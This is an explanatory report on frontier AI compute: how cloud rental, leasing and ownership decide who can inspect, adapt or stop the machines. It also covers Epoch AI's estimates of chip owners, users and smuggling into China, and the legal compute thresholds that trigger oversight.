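# Who can inspect, adapt and refuse frontier AI compute: rented cloud capacity, owned hardware and oversight

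## Renting, leasing and owning AI compute

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Nearly all of it comes from accelerators, chips built for the bulk arithmetic that modern models require. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most widely used. AMD makes competing GPUs, Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has its Trainium chips. Because accelerators are expensive, need purpose-built data centres and draw a lot of electricity, most organisations that use advanced AI, including some of the best-known laboratories, work on machines that someone else owns.

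Organisations can pay for AI compute by the request or by the hour, lease it for several years, or buy the hardware outright. These terms largely determine who can see what the machines are doing, change it, stop it or continue despite objections.

### From one chip to a data centre

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model, until its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model. Training in particular takes more arithmetic than any single chip could do in a practical amount of time. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its Grok 4 model. An Nvidia A100, the chip that probably trained OpenAI's GPT-4, performs roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. One A100 running without a break would take more than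 50,000 years to train Grok 4, and the 25,000 A100s that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 would take about two years.

xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, a later Nvidia chip that has become the common yardstick. To express any stock of accelerators in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each good for about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures peak arithmetic only, and real workloads get less out of a chip than its peak.

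Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would go from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 2.5 million in two years, or fewer if developers let their runs last longer. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a rough outside estimate of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest models of 2026.

Thousands of chips can work efficiently on one training run only if they exchange results quickly, so they have to sit close together. Nvidia's standard rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, so it needs liquid coolant running through plates on the chips. A cluster is a set of such racks on one fast network. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* describes the company's Colossus cluster as 200,000 GPUs in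 a single interconnected system.

A data centre is the building or campus that houses the racks, including its power supply and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest in November 2026 was the New Carlisle, Indiana, site that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. An operator can divide one site among many jobs and customers.

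An inference request occupies a small part of a cluster for a few seconds, but millions of requests arrive at once. Even so, serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's calculation from the company's share prospectus (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use.

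### From hosted models to owned sites

A company that calls a hosted model sends text over the internet to a model on someone else's machines and gets text back. It holds no compute and never receives the weights. More than one supplier may be involved. For example, customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Anthropic's Claude models through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

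A customer, or tenant, who rents a virtual machine gets a simulated computer. The provider runs software called a hypervisor that divides a physical server into several virtual machines, and each tenant has administrator rights inside its own. The tenant decides what runs there, so it can load an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), retrain it, remove its safety training, or build something from scratch. But the provider controls the hypervisor, which normally lets it pause the virtual machine, delete it or copy its memory. Confidential computing uses hardware encryption to hide a tenant's data and code from the provider during processing. It is meant to stop the provider from reading copied memory, but the provider can still pause or delete the machine.

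A tenant that rents a whole server installs its own operating system directly on the machine, without the provider's hypervisor, and shares it with no other tenant. The provider still owns the surrounding network and storage. It also usually keeps a separate management processor on the board, which its staff can use to switch the server off or wipe it for the next customer.

A dedicated cluster is the same arrangement at the scale of a building, often for years at a time. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reported that Anthropic took all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, on such terms. The tenant decides how to divide the machines among its jobs, while the provider's staff replace the parts that fail. It can be unclear who the provider is when several companies are involved. Financial Express' *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal* describes one such case. Hut 8,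 a bitcoin miner turned data-centre builder, is constructing and will operate a site in Texas. Nvidia holds the lease on the site, and the cloud company Lambda puts Nvidia chips inside and sells the capacity to Anthropic.

In colocation, the user brings machines it owns or leases and rents only the space. The landlord supplies power, cooling and physical security. In some contracts, the landlord's technicians also handle the hardware.

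Finally, an owner-operator owns both the chips and the site and runs its own work there. Most organisations cannot afford this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Google and Meta own most of the compute their AI divisions use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. An owner-operator still relies on the chipmaker for spare parts and for firmware, the signed low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Its ownership may also be incomplete, because outside investors may hold a share of the site or lenders may have a claim on it.

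### Anthropic Direct

Some arrangements don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In one, which Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus calls Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips directly and houses them in dedicated facilities that partners run for it. The partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The first facility opened in 2026, and Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

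Anthropic has two reasons for this approach. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute, own stakes in the company, sell its models and compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that they could put their own needs first. It also wants to lease buildings early and choose the chips later, so that it can install the best hardware available when each building is ready.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes who owns what in a deployment of more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Five other companies, one for each site, own the buildings and lease them to Fluidstack, which leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, guarantees much of the debt on the racks, and Google supports the rent that Fluidstack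 owes. In another arrangement, the owners are financial investors. Macquarie (2026) announced in August that its funds and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, would own a platform that builds and operates data centres and leases them to Anthropic.

Neither side can cancel Anthropic's Broadcom-related leases except on default, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. This gives Anthropic a firmer hold than an ordinary tenant has, but it owns neither the racks nor the buildings. If it stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can step into the building lease if Fluidstack misses its rent. A competitor could therefore become the leaseholder even if Anthropic has paid in full. Anthropic would not necessarily lose the capacity, but an owner of both the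 chips and the site would not face this risk.

### Four powers

It helps to ask of every company in such a chain, and of the state, which of four things it can do.

Inspecting AI compute means finding out what the machines are computing, including which model, on what data, for whom and, at the fullest, what the weights contain. Much of what a provider learns falls well short of that. Anthropic's warning that its cloud partners have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", for example, concerns information a supplier can get from contracts and sales without looking at any calculations. Outsiders learn even less. Satellite images can reveal a data centre by its cooling equipment, but the user may be on another continent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not settle who uses it, because customers reach many of these systems through the cloud.

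Adapting AI compute means changing the model, the software around it or the way the hardware behaves. A tenant with a virtual machine can rewrite a model completely and still have no control over the chip's firmware.

Refusing means denying or ending someone's use of compute, or choosing to stop using it oneself. Keeping running means continuing the work after someone else has refused, which depends on practical things such as a second copy of the weights, spare parts, staff and electricity. A tenant with a backup of its own model can restart on another cluster if it loses one, but a user of a closed hosted model has no copy to restart and can only rebuild its product around a different model.

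Refusal needs splitting up, because suppliers, customers and states refuse by different means.

A supplier can refuse a customer outright by closing an account, ending a lease, withdrawing a model or declining to sell chips. It can also refuse in part, as when a cloud company serves its own products first in a shortage and meets only some of a customer's demand. Anthropic told investors that its outside compute might be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

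A customer refuses by leaving, and how easily it can leave varies widely along the compute supply chain. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, point out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. Anthropic has no such freedom with most of its own suppliers. It can end its Google and Amazon contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, and it owes a minimum sum however little it uses. The SpaceX agreements are an exception, because either side will be able to end them on 90 days' notice. A developer bound by minimum payments can still stop a training run, for safety or any other reason, but it must keep paying for the idle machines, and that cost may affect its decision.

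States can use the law to deny access to compute. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, and Nvidia and AMD have designed weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, to fit within the limits. Blocking a chip's sale does not by itself prevent its use, since Chinese companies can also obtain cloud compute offshore, according to Epoch AI. To prevent that use, a state must also restrict cloud providers.

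The table shows roughly who holds each power. "User" means the organisation whose work is running, and "provider" means whoever supplies the model, the machines or the building. A government can by law demand records or access in every row, so the "Inspect" column shows only what the parties can see without such a demand.

| Arrangement | Inspect | Adapt | Refuse | Keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
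| Calling a hosted model | Provider; user sees only its own requests and the replies | Provider; user within the options on offer | Provider or user, often at short notice; government through the provider | Provider; user only by switching models |
| Renting a virtual machine | User inside the machine; provider from the layer below, unless encryption prevents it | User for model and software; provider for the host; chipmaker for firmware | Provider or user; government through the provider | User only with copies and capacity elsewhere |
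| Renting a whole server | User for all it runs; provider for network traffic and power draw | User from the operating system up; provider for management hardware; chipmaker for firmware | Provider or user; government through the provider | User only with copies and capacity elsewhere |
| Leasing a dedicated cluster | User; provider for traffic, power draw and physical state | User for software and scheduling; provider for hardware; chipmaker for firmware | Provider or user, as the contract allows; government through the provider | User until the lease ends, if the provider honours it |
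| Own or leased chips in another's building | User; building operator for power draw and physical state | User; chipmaker for firmware | Landlord over space and power; chip lessor on default; government through any of them or the user | User, if it can keep the site or move the chips |
| Owning chips and site | User | User; chipmaker for firmware | Chipmaker over new chips, parts and updates; government through the owner | User, while power, parts and staff last |

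The entries for government change most as you move down the table. When someone rents compute, a government can order an intermediary to cut them off. When an organisation owns and runs its own hardware, the government has to compel that organisation itself, or have acted earlier, when the chips were sold. It is harder to say how much an intermediary sees and how quickly it can act, and the answers may not follow the order of the rows. A provider may know little about a tenant that encrypts its work, and an owner that needs regular firmware updates may be less independent than the last row implies.

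## How to find out who owns and who uses the accelerators

Chipmakers do not consistently publish how many accelerators they sell, and the large cloud companies keep the number at each location secret. Anyone without the legal power to demand the records has to estimate ownership and use from company accounts, customs data, satellite images and leaks. Epoch AI counts separately who owns the chips and who uses them. The two counts differ considerably, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use.

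### From sales to owners

Epoch AI starts with sales. For Nvidia, it takes the company's reported revenue, splits it among products using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each product's revenue by an average price drawn from press and analyst reports. For example, $30 billion in revenue at $30,000 a chip would imply a million chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* sets out a different method for Google's TPUs. Broadcom supplies them, so Epoch AI uses Broadcom's earnings to estimate roughly what Google spent, then divides that by a price based on the cost of the parts plus an estimate of Broadcom's profit. For Amazon's Trainium, it works from the size of known data centres. For Huawei, whose Ascend chips are China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia, it relies on outside analysts.

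According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the Nvidia estimates are the most reliable and the Amazon estimates the least reliable. In most of the 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

The next step is to estimate each buyer's share of the chips. Most of the work concerns Nvidia, which sells to many companies, often through server manufacturers. In several quarters Nvidia reported that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes that term to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers", which Nvidia also uses, to mean those four plus Meta. It then uses analysts' estimates to split the total. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, put Microsoft at 19% of all Nvidia revenue, or about 21% of data-centre revenue.

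A company's capital spending can be used to check estimates of how much it buys from Nvidia. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had held through 2025, the proportion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the estimated share to about 13%.

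The biggest buyers pay less per chip, so their share of revenue is slightly smaller than their share of chips. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With half the market and a 10% discount, that is 0.95 / 0.9, or about 6% more chips.

Some owners' chips can be estimated more directly. Epoch AI counts xAI's chips from the capacity of its two Memphis sites. CoreWeave, the largest cloud company specialising in AI, disclosed 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024. After that it disclosed only its power, which reached 850 megawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the extra power into chips using Nvidia's sales mix, then checked the estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet should have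 earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

Epoch AI assigns every Trainium chip to Amazon, every TPU sold through 2025 to Google, and every Huawei chip to a single "China" category. It puts about a quarter of all Nvidia compute under "Other", which probably consists mostly of smaller cloud companies.

Epoch AI runs these inputs through a Monte Carlo model, which draws a value for each uncertain quantity thousands of times. The median is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles mark the 90% interval. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that two companies' intervals can overlap without putting their ranking in doubt, because a mistake about Nvidia's total sales would move both companies' estimates in the same direction. It also warns against using the figures to value anyone's assets. Epoch AI credits a jointly owned site to the technology company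 involved, whatever share outside investors hold.

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic and ignore memory and the speed of links between chips, which matter a lot when a model is answering requests. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. A company's share of H100-equivalents may therefore be a poor guide to its share of the capacity to serve agents.

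### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of those (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). Chinese companies' combined share was just over 5%, less than that of any of the leading US hyperscalers, and had been shrinking. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as their main source of computing power, at least on paper.

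The 5% covers chips that Chinese companies bought openly, but not smuggled chips or the capacity these companies rent in other countries. On the American side, Epoch AI omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

These figures are already old, because the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, or two-fifths of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025.

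The new TPUs can't all be counted as Google's either. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of them in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI has said it will revisit its rule. Counting them as Anthropic's would not always be right. In the leasing deal described earlier, the legal owner is a financing company that runs no AI.

### From owners to users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), released in September, estimates use by the capacity each of five developers had available for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, whoever owned it. It does not try to measure how busy the chips were. The five include SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI, which SpaceX acquired), Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. The last two are the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta.

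| Developer | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | An estimated share of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo putting it at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | An estimated share of Meta's fleet |
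| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Chip counts at its Memphis sites |

The evidence varies widely in quality. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, and Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales mix to convert that into a chip count. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

The Anthropic figure depends on an estimate in a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) multiplies about 1,377 megawatts by 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, for a blend of Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, to reach 1.19 million. However, Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's, which fits poorly with the memo's estimate that it had nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the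 year, or paid less for it because so much of it was Trainium and TPU. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Epoch AI puts at 470,000 H100-equivalents, makes a total of over a million easier to believe.

Google does not say how much of its fleet DeepMind gets. Its finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, whose customers include users of DeepMind's own Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. That would be about 1.58 million of the 3.42 million H100-equivalents that Google probably had running. DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Meta's chips are also hard to divide by use, because the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users take perhaps half of them. Epoch AI calls its Meta split "pretty rough". Its SpaceXAI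 estimate is much tighter, although the documentation now gives a median of 635,000 instead of 615,000.

If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are 25% of the world's compute, the total is about 20 million. The medians for the five developers' use add up to about 6.1 million, or 31% of that total. OpenAI and Anthropic alone account for about 2.9 million, or 15%.

But 20 million is the number sold, and some of those chips were still in transit or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation. The table counts running chips, so 16 million is the fairer comparison, and it raises the five developers' share to 38% and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share to 18%. If the delay is two quarters, about 12 million chips were running, and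 OpenAI and Anthropic's share is 24%. The five developers' share would rise too, but by less than dividing the same chip count by 12 million would suggest, because a longer delay also means fewer running chips at Google and Meta.

Epoch AI's choice of which cloud machines to count also affects who appears to be in control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and sells access to them, and Epoch AI leaves that capacity out of OpenAI's total. Including it could add up to about 25% to the total. Epoch AI does count the equivalent machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them. Neither developer can necessarily move these machines to other work.

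For an overseer, a public body that checks how compute is used, the owners' table and the users' table list different sets of companies. The 2.9 million H100-equivalents used by OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly listed under Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google in the owners' table. An overseer that watched only the five developers would probably miss more than half of all running AI compute, some of which trains recommendation systems or serves open-weight models. That share may shrink. Epoch AI illustrates the trend with a simple projection in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years.

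### Estimating smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the largest gap in the Chinese figures, and Epoch AI now lists them under a separate owner category. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on evidence from both the supply and demand sides of the trade.

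Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations of exported chips that left legal supply chains. The cases cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Nobody has publicly shown where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

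Most smuggling presumably goes unnoticed, so Epoch AI scales the total up. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of it, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. After a discount for allegations that may be false or overstated, its median estimate is 530,000. That figure depends mostly on the detection rate. Epoch AI treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible, and there is little evidence to narrow the range.

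Epoch AI estimates the Chinese side of the trade by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters found dozens of vendors in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes each handles between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

Other estimates are of similar size. For the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS (2025) calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. The CNAS model puts smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents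 for 2024 and 2025 together. These estimates support each other less than they appear to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled its own resale estimate on the CNAS method.

Customs records offer a more independent test. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling through Malaysia but doesn't prove it. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted diverted chips in six months of government records and concluded that its count almost certainly understates the true volume.

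If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 was smuggled. At the top of Epoch's range, most of it was, but all the smuggled chips in China would still have totaled less than the median estimate for OpenAI in the table above.

### Where the chips are

A company may keep its machines outside its home country, and their location affects which government can most easily impose rules on them. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first worldwide count of public cloud locations that offer GPUs. "Public" here means open to any paying customer, not state-owned. They listed every cloud region that six large American and Chinese providers ran in October 2023. A region is a cluster of linked data centres that a customer can choose.

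One survey found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions had GPUs. China had 27 of the regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. The United States had newer chips than China. H100s, then the newest, were available only in eight American regions and one Dutch region, while China's regions mostly offered the V100, which dates from 2017.

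"Compute North vs. Compute South" uses "Compute North" for countries whose chips are suitable for training, "Compute South" for those better equipped to run finished models, and "Compute Deserts" for those with no public cloud GPUs. Thirteen countries, including Switzerland and Taiwan, offered nothing newer than the V100. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions, none with GPUs.

The census counts a region with a few dozen chips the same as one with tens of thousands, a serious limitation that the paper acknowledges. None of the ten experts interviewed for it could or would give quantities. The census also leaves out TPUs and private clusters. It shows where a customer could rent a given chip in late 2023, and much has changed since.

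Epoch AI's newer method, released in October 2026, tracks hardware through customs records and adds domestic production. Using this method, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. China's share is about double what Chinese companies own on paper. Adding smuggled chips, which are about 3% of the world's compute by the median estimate, would raise the Chinese ownership share to about 8%. The rest of the gap could come from the different dates and wide uncertainty intervals of the two estimates.

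Data on individual sites are thinner for China than for the United States. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on large clusters to compare countries, but treated the Chinese totals as lower bounds. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because too little information was available.

### Private and public ownership

Companies own most of the large machines too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that they held about 80% of the computing performance in its database, while countries that once led in scientific supercomputing, such as Britain, Germany and Japan, had become marginal. Older supercomputer rankings are a misleading guide to who owns AI compute, because governments paid for most scientific supercomputers for academic and military research, and few suit training AI models. On the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, for example,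 China had 32% of the machines, the United States 25% and the European Union 21%, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues.

Governments have since sponsored AI data centres, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". These projects brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, with Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain among the main customers. Epoch AI notes that the label has no clear definition and that companies generally own the machines, so a government that backed a national cluster may still have to ask a private operator what is running on it.

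## How to set the amount of compute that triggers oversight

No overseer could inspect every job on the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were running at the end of 2025, and most of those jobs pose no special danger. Lawmakers have therefore set thresholds for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers of models above a threshold must report them, test them or guard them more closely, while smaller models are mostly exempt.

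### Why governments count compute

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. Governments can deny someone access to chips because they are physical objects, whereas anybody can copy an algorithm. Officials can also count chips and work out how fast they run. Few companies can design or make these chips, so a rule binding those companies reaches nearly every buyer.

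*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the trade in nuclear equipment. Each dual-use good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

The uncertainty about who uses the world's chips shows that data centers are easier to detect than what happens inside them. An overseer usually needs a legal reporting requirement to learn whose cluster it is and what it is for.

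Governments can use compute to see who is developing what, steer resources towards work they favour, or stop work that breaks the rules. Heim and colleagues warn that the same tools can expose private data, entrench powerful companies and serve authoritarian states. They would limit controls to large-scale AI compute, restrict the information officials may request, and let companies go to court. They also think advance controls suit only harms too large to compensate afterwards. Ordinary penalties can deal with most other misuse.

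### From reporting to a global pause

The lightest proposal is to require developers to report large training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, examines when best to require the report. Up to a year before a run, a developer has only a rough idea of the model's size. After training, the estimate is exact, but it is too late for prevention. The study recommends requiring the report when the developer commits the chips, typically days to two weeks before the run starts. Because there is no model to test at that stage, it also recommends a second report after training and a third when the developer has finished the model.

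A register of large clusters would help an overseer find any developers that don't report. Erben and colleagues suggest compiling one from public announcements, compulsory disclosure and chip sellers' records of big sales. They would use satellite surveillance and energy tracking only for developers already under suspicion. A weakness of a European register is that most large clusters and chip sellers are outside the EU.

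Reporting and registration help an overseer inspect, and licensing would also give it the power to refuse. In Belfield's scheme, developers first notify the government of a planned run. Later they submit a case that the run is acceptably safe, as the operators of nuclear power plants do, and eventually they need approval before they start. A company that rejected oversight could not accumulate the chips for a frontier run. Belfield expects compliance to cost little relative to development, because only a few companies can train such models and they do so once or twice a year. Belfield acknowledges that this depends on frontier training staying expensive.

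Belfield proposes extending the scheme abroad through an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would check each country's regulation. Under a companion treaty, only countries that passed this check could import the most advanced chips.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a regime that could halt all training above a compute ceiling. It would combine limits built into the hardware, tracking of chips and their users, and legal controls on exports and production. They prefer a ceiling to a test of dangerous abilities because evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, and a ceiling can stop a run before the model exists.

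None of the international schemes is ready to use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that they depend on devices, such as tamper-resistant meters on chips, that do not yet exist in a suitable form. Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves don't assume that governments have the will to build the regime.

### Where the law draws the line

Existing laws are much closer to the reporting end of this range. The thresholds below are as of the start of December 2026.

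| Instrument | Line | Consequence of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations to train a model | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | In force |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Safety disclosures and incident reports | Enacted |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations to train a model; separate line for clusters | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
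| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Disclosures and incident reports, with audits for larger developers | Bill; one sponsor is rewriting it |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but a developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The duties on developers of these models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to investigate developers, order changes and impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

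No federal statute in the United States sets a compute threshold for AI models. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 order, and in June 2026 signed one that set up only voluntary reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. States have filled part of the gap. Illinois legislators passed a bill, SB 315, that resembles the California and New York laws and adds independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

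The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would write the 10²⁶ threshold into federal law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding.

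The original bill would have stopped states from adding safety duties. Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan may go ahead alone. The bill lapses when the new Congress takes over in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

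### How many chips 10²⁶ operations take

A total number of operations is hard to picture, but anyone can convert it into chips and days:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak performance that chips achieve in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, and Erben and colleagues put utilisation at usually 20% to 60% when training language models.

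An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 35% utilisation it does about 346 trillion, or 1.25 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 80 million chip-hours. A developer that wants to finish in 90 days (2,160 hours) needs about 37,000 chips.

| Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ operations | H100s for 10²⁶ in 90 days | H100s for 10²⁵ in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
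| 20% | 140 million | 65,000 | 6,500 |
| 35% | 80 million | 37,000 | 3,700 |
| 60% | 47 million | 22,000 | 2,200 |

An H100 does roughly twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, so a developer that trains entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could halve the chip-hours. The total counted under the law would stay the same, because the laws count operations regardless of precision.

The 2023 order's second threshold covered clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 35% utilisation, such a cluster would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. Amazon's New Carlisle site could do so in about a week.

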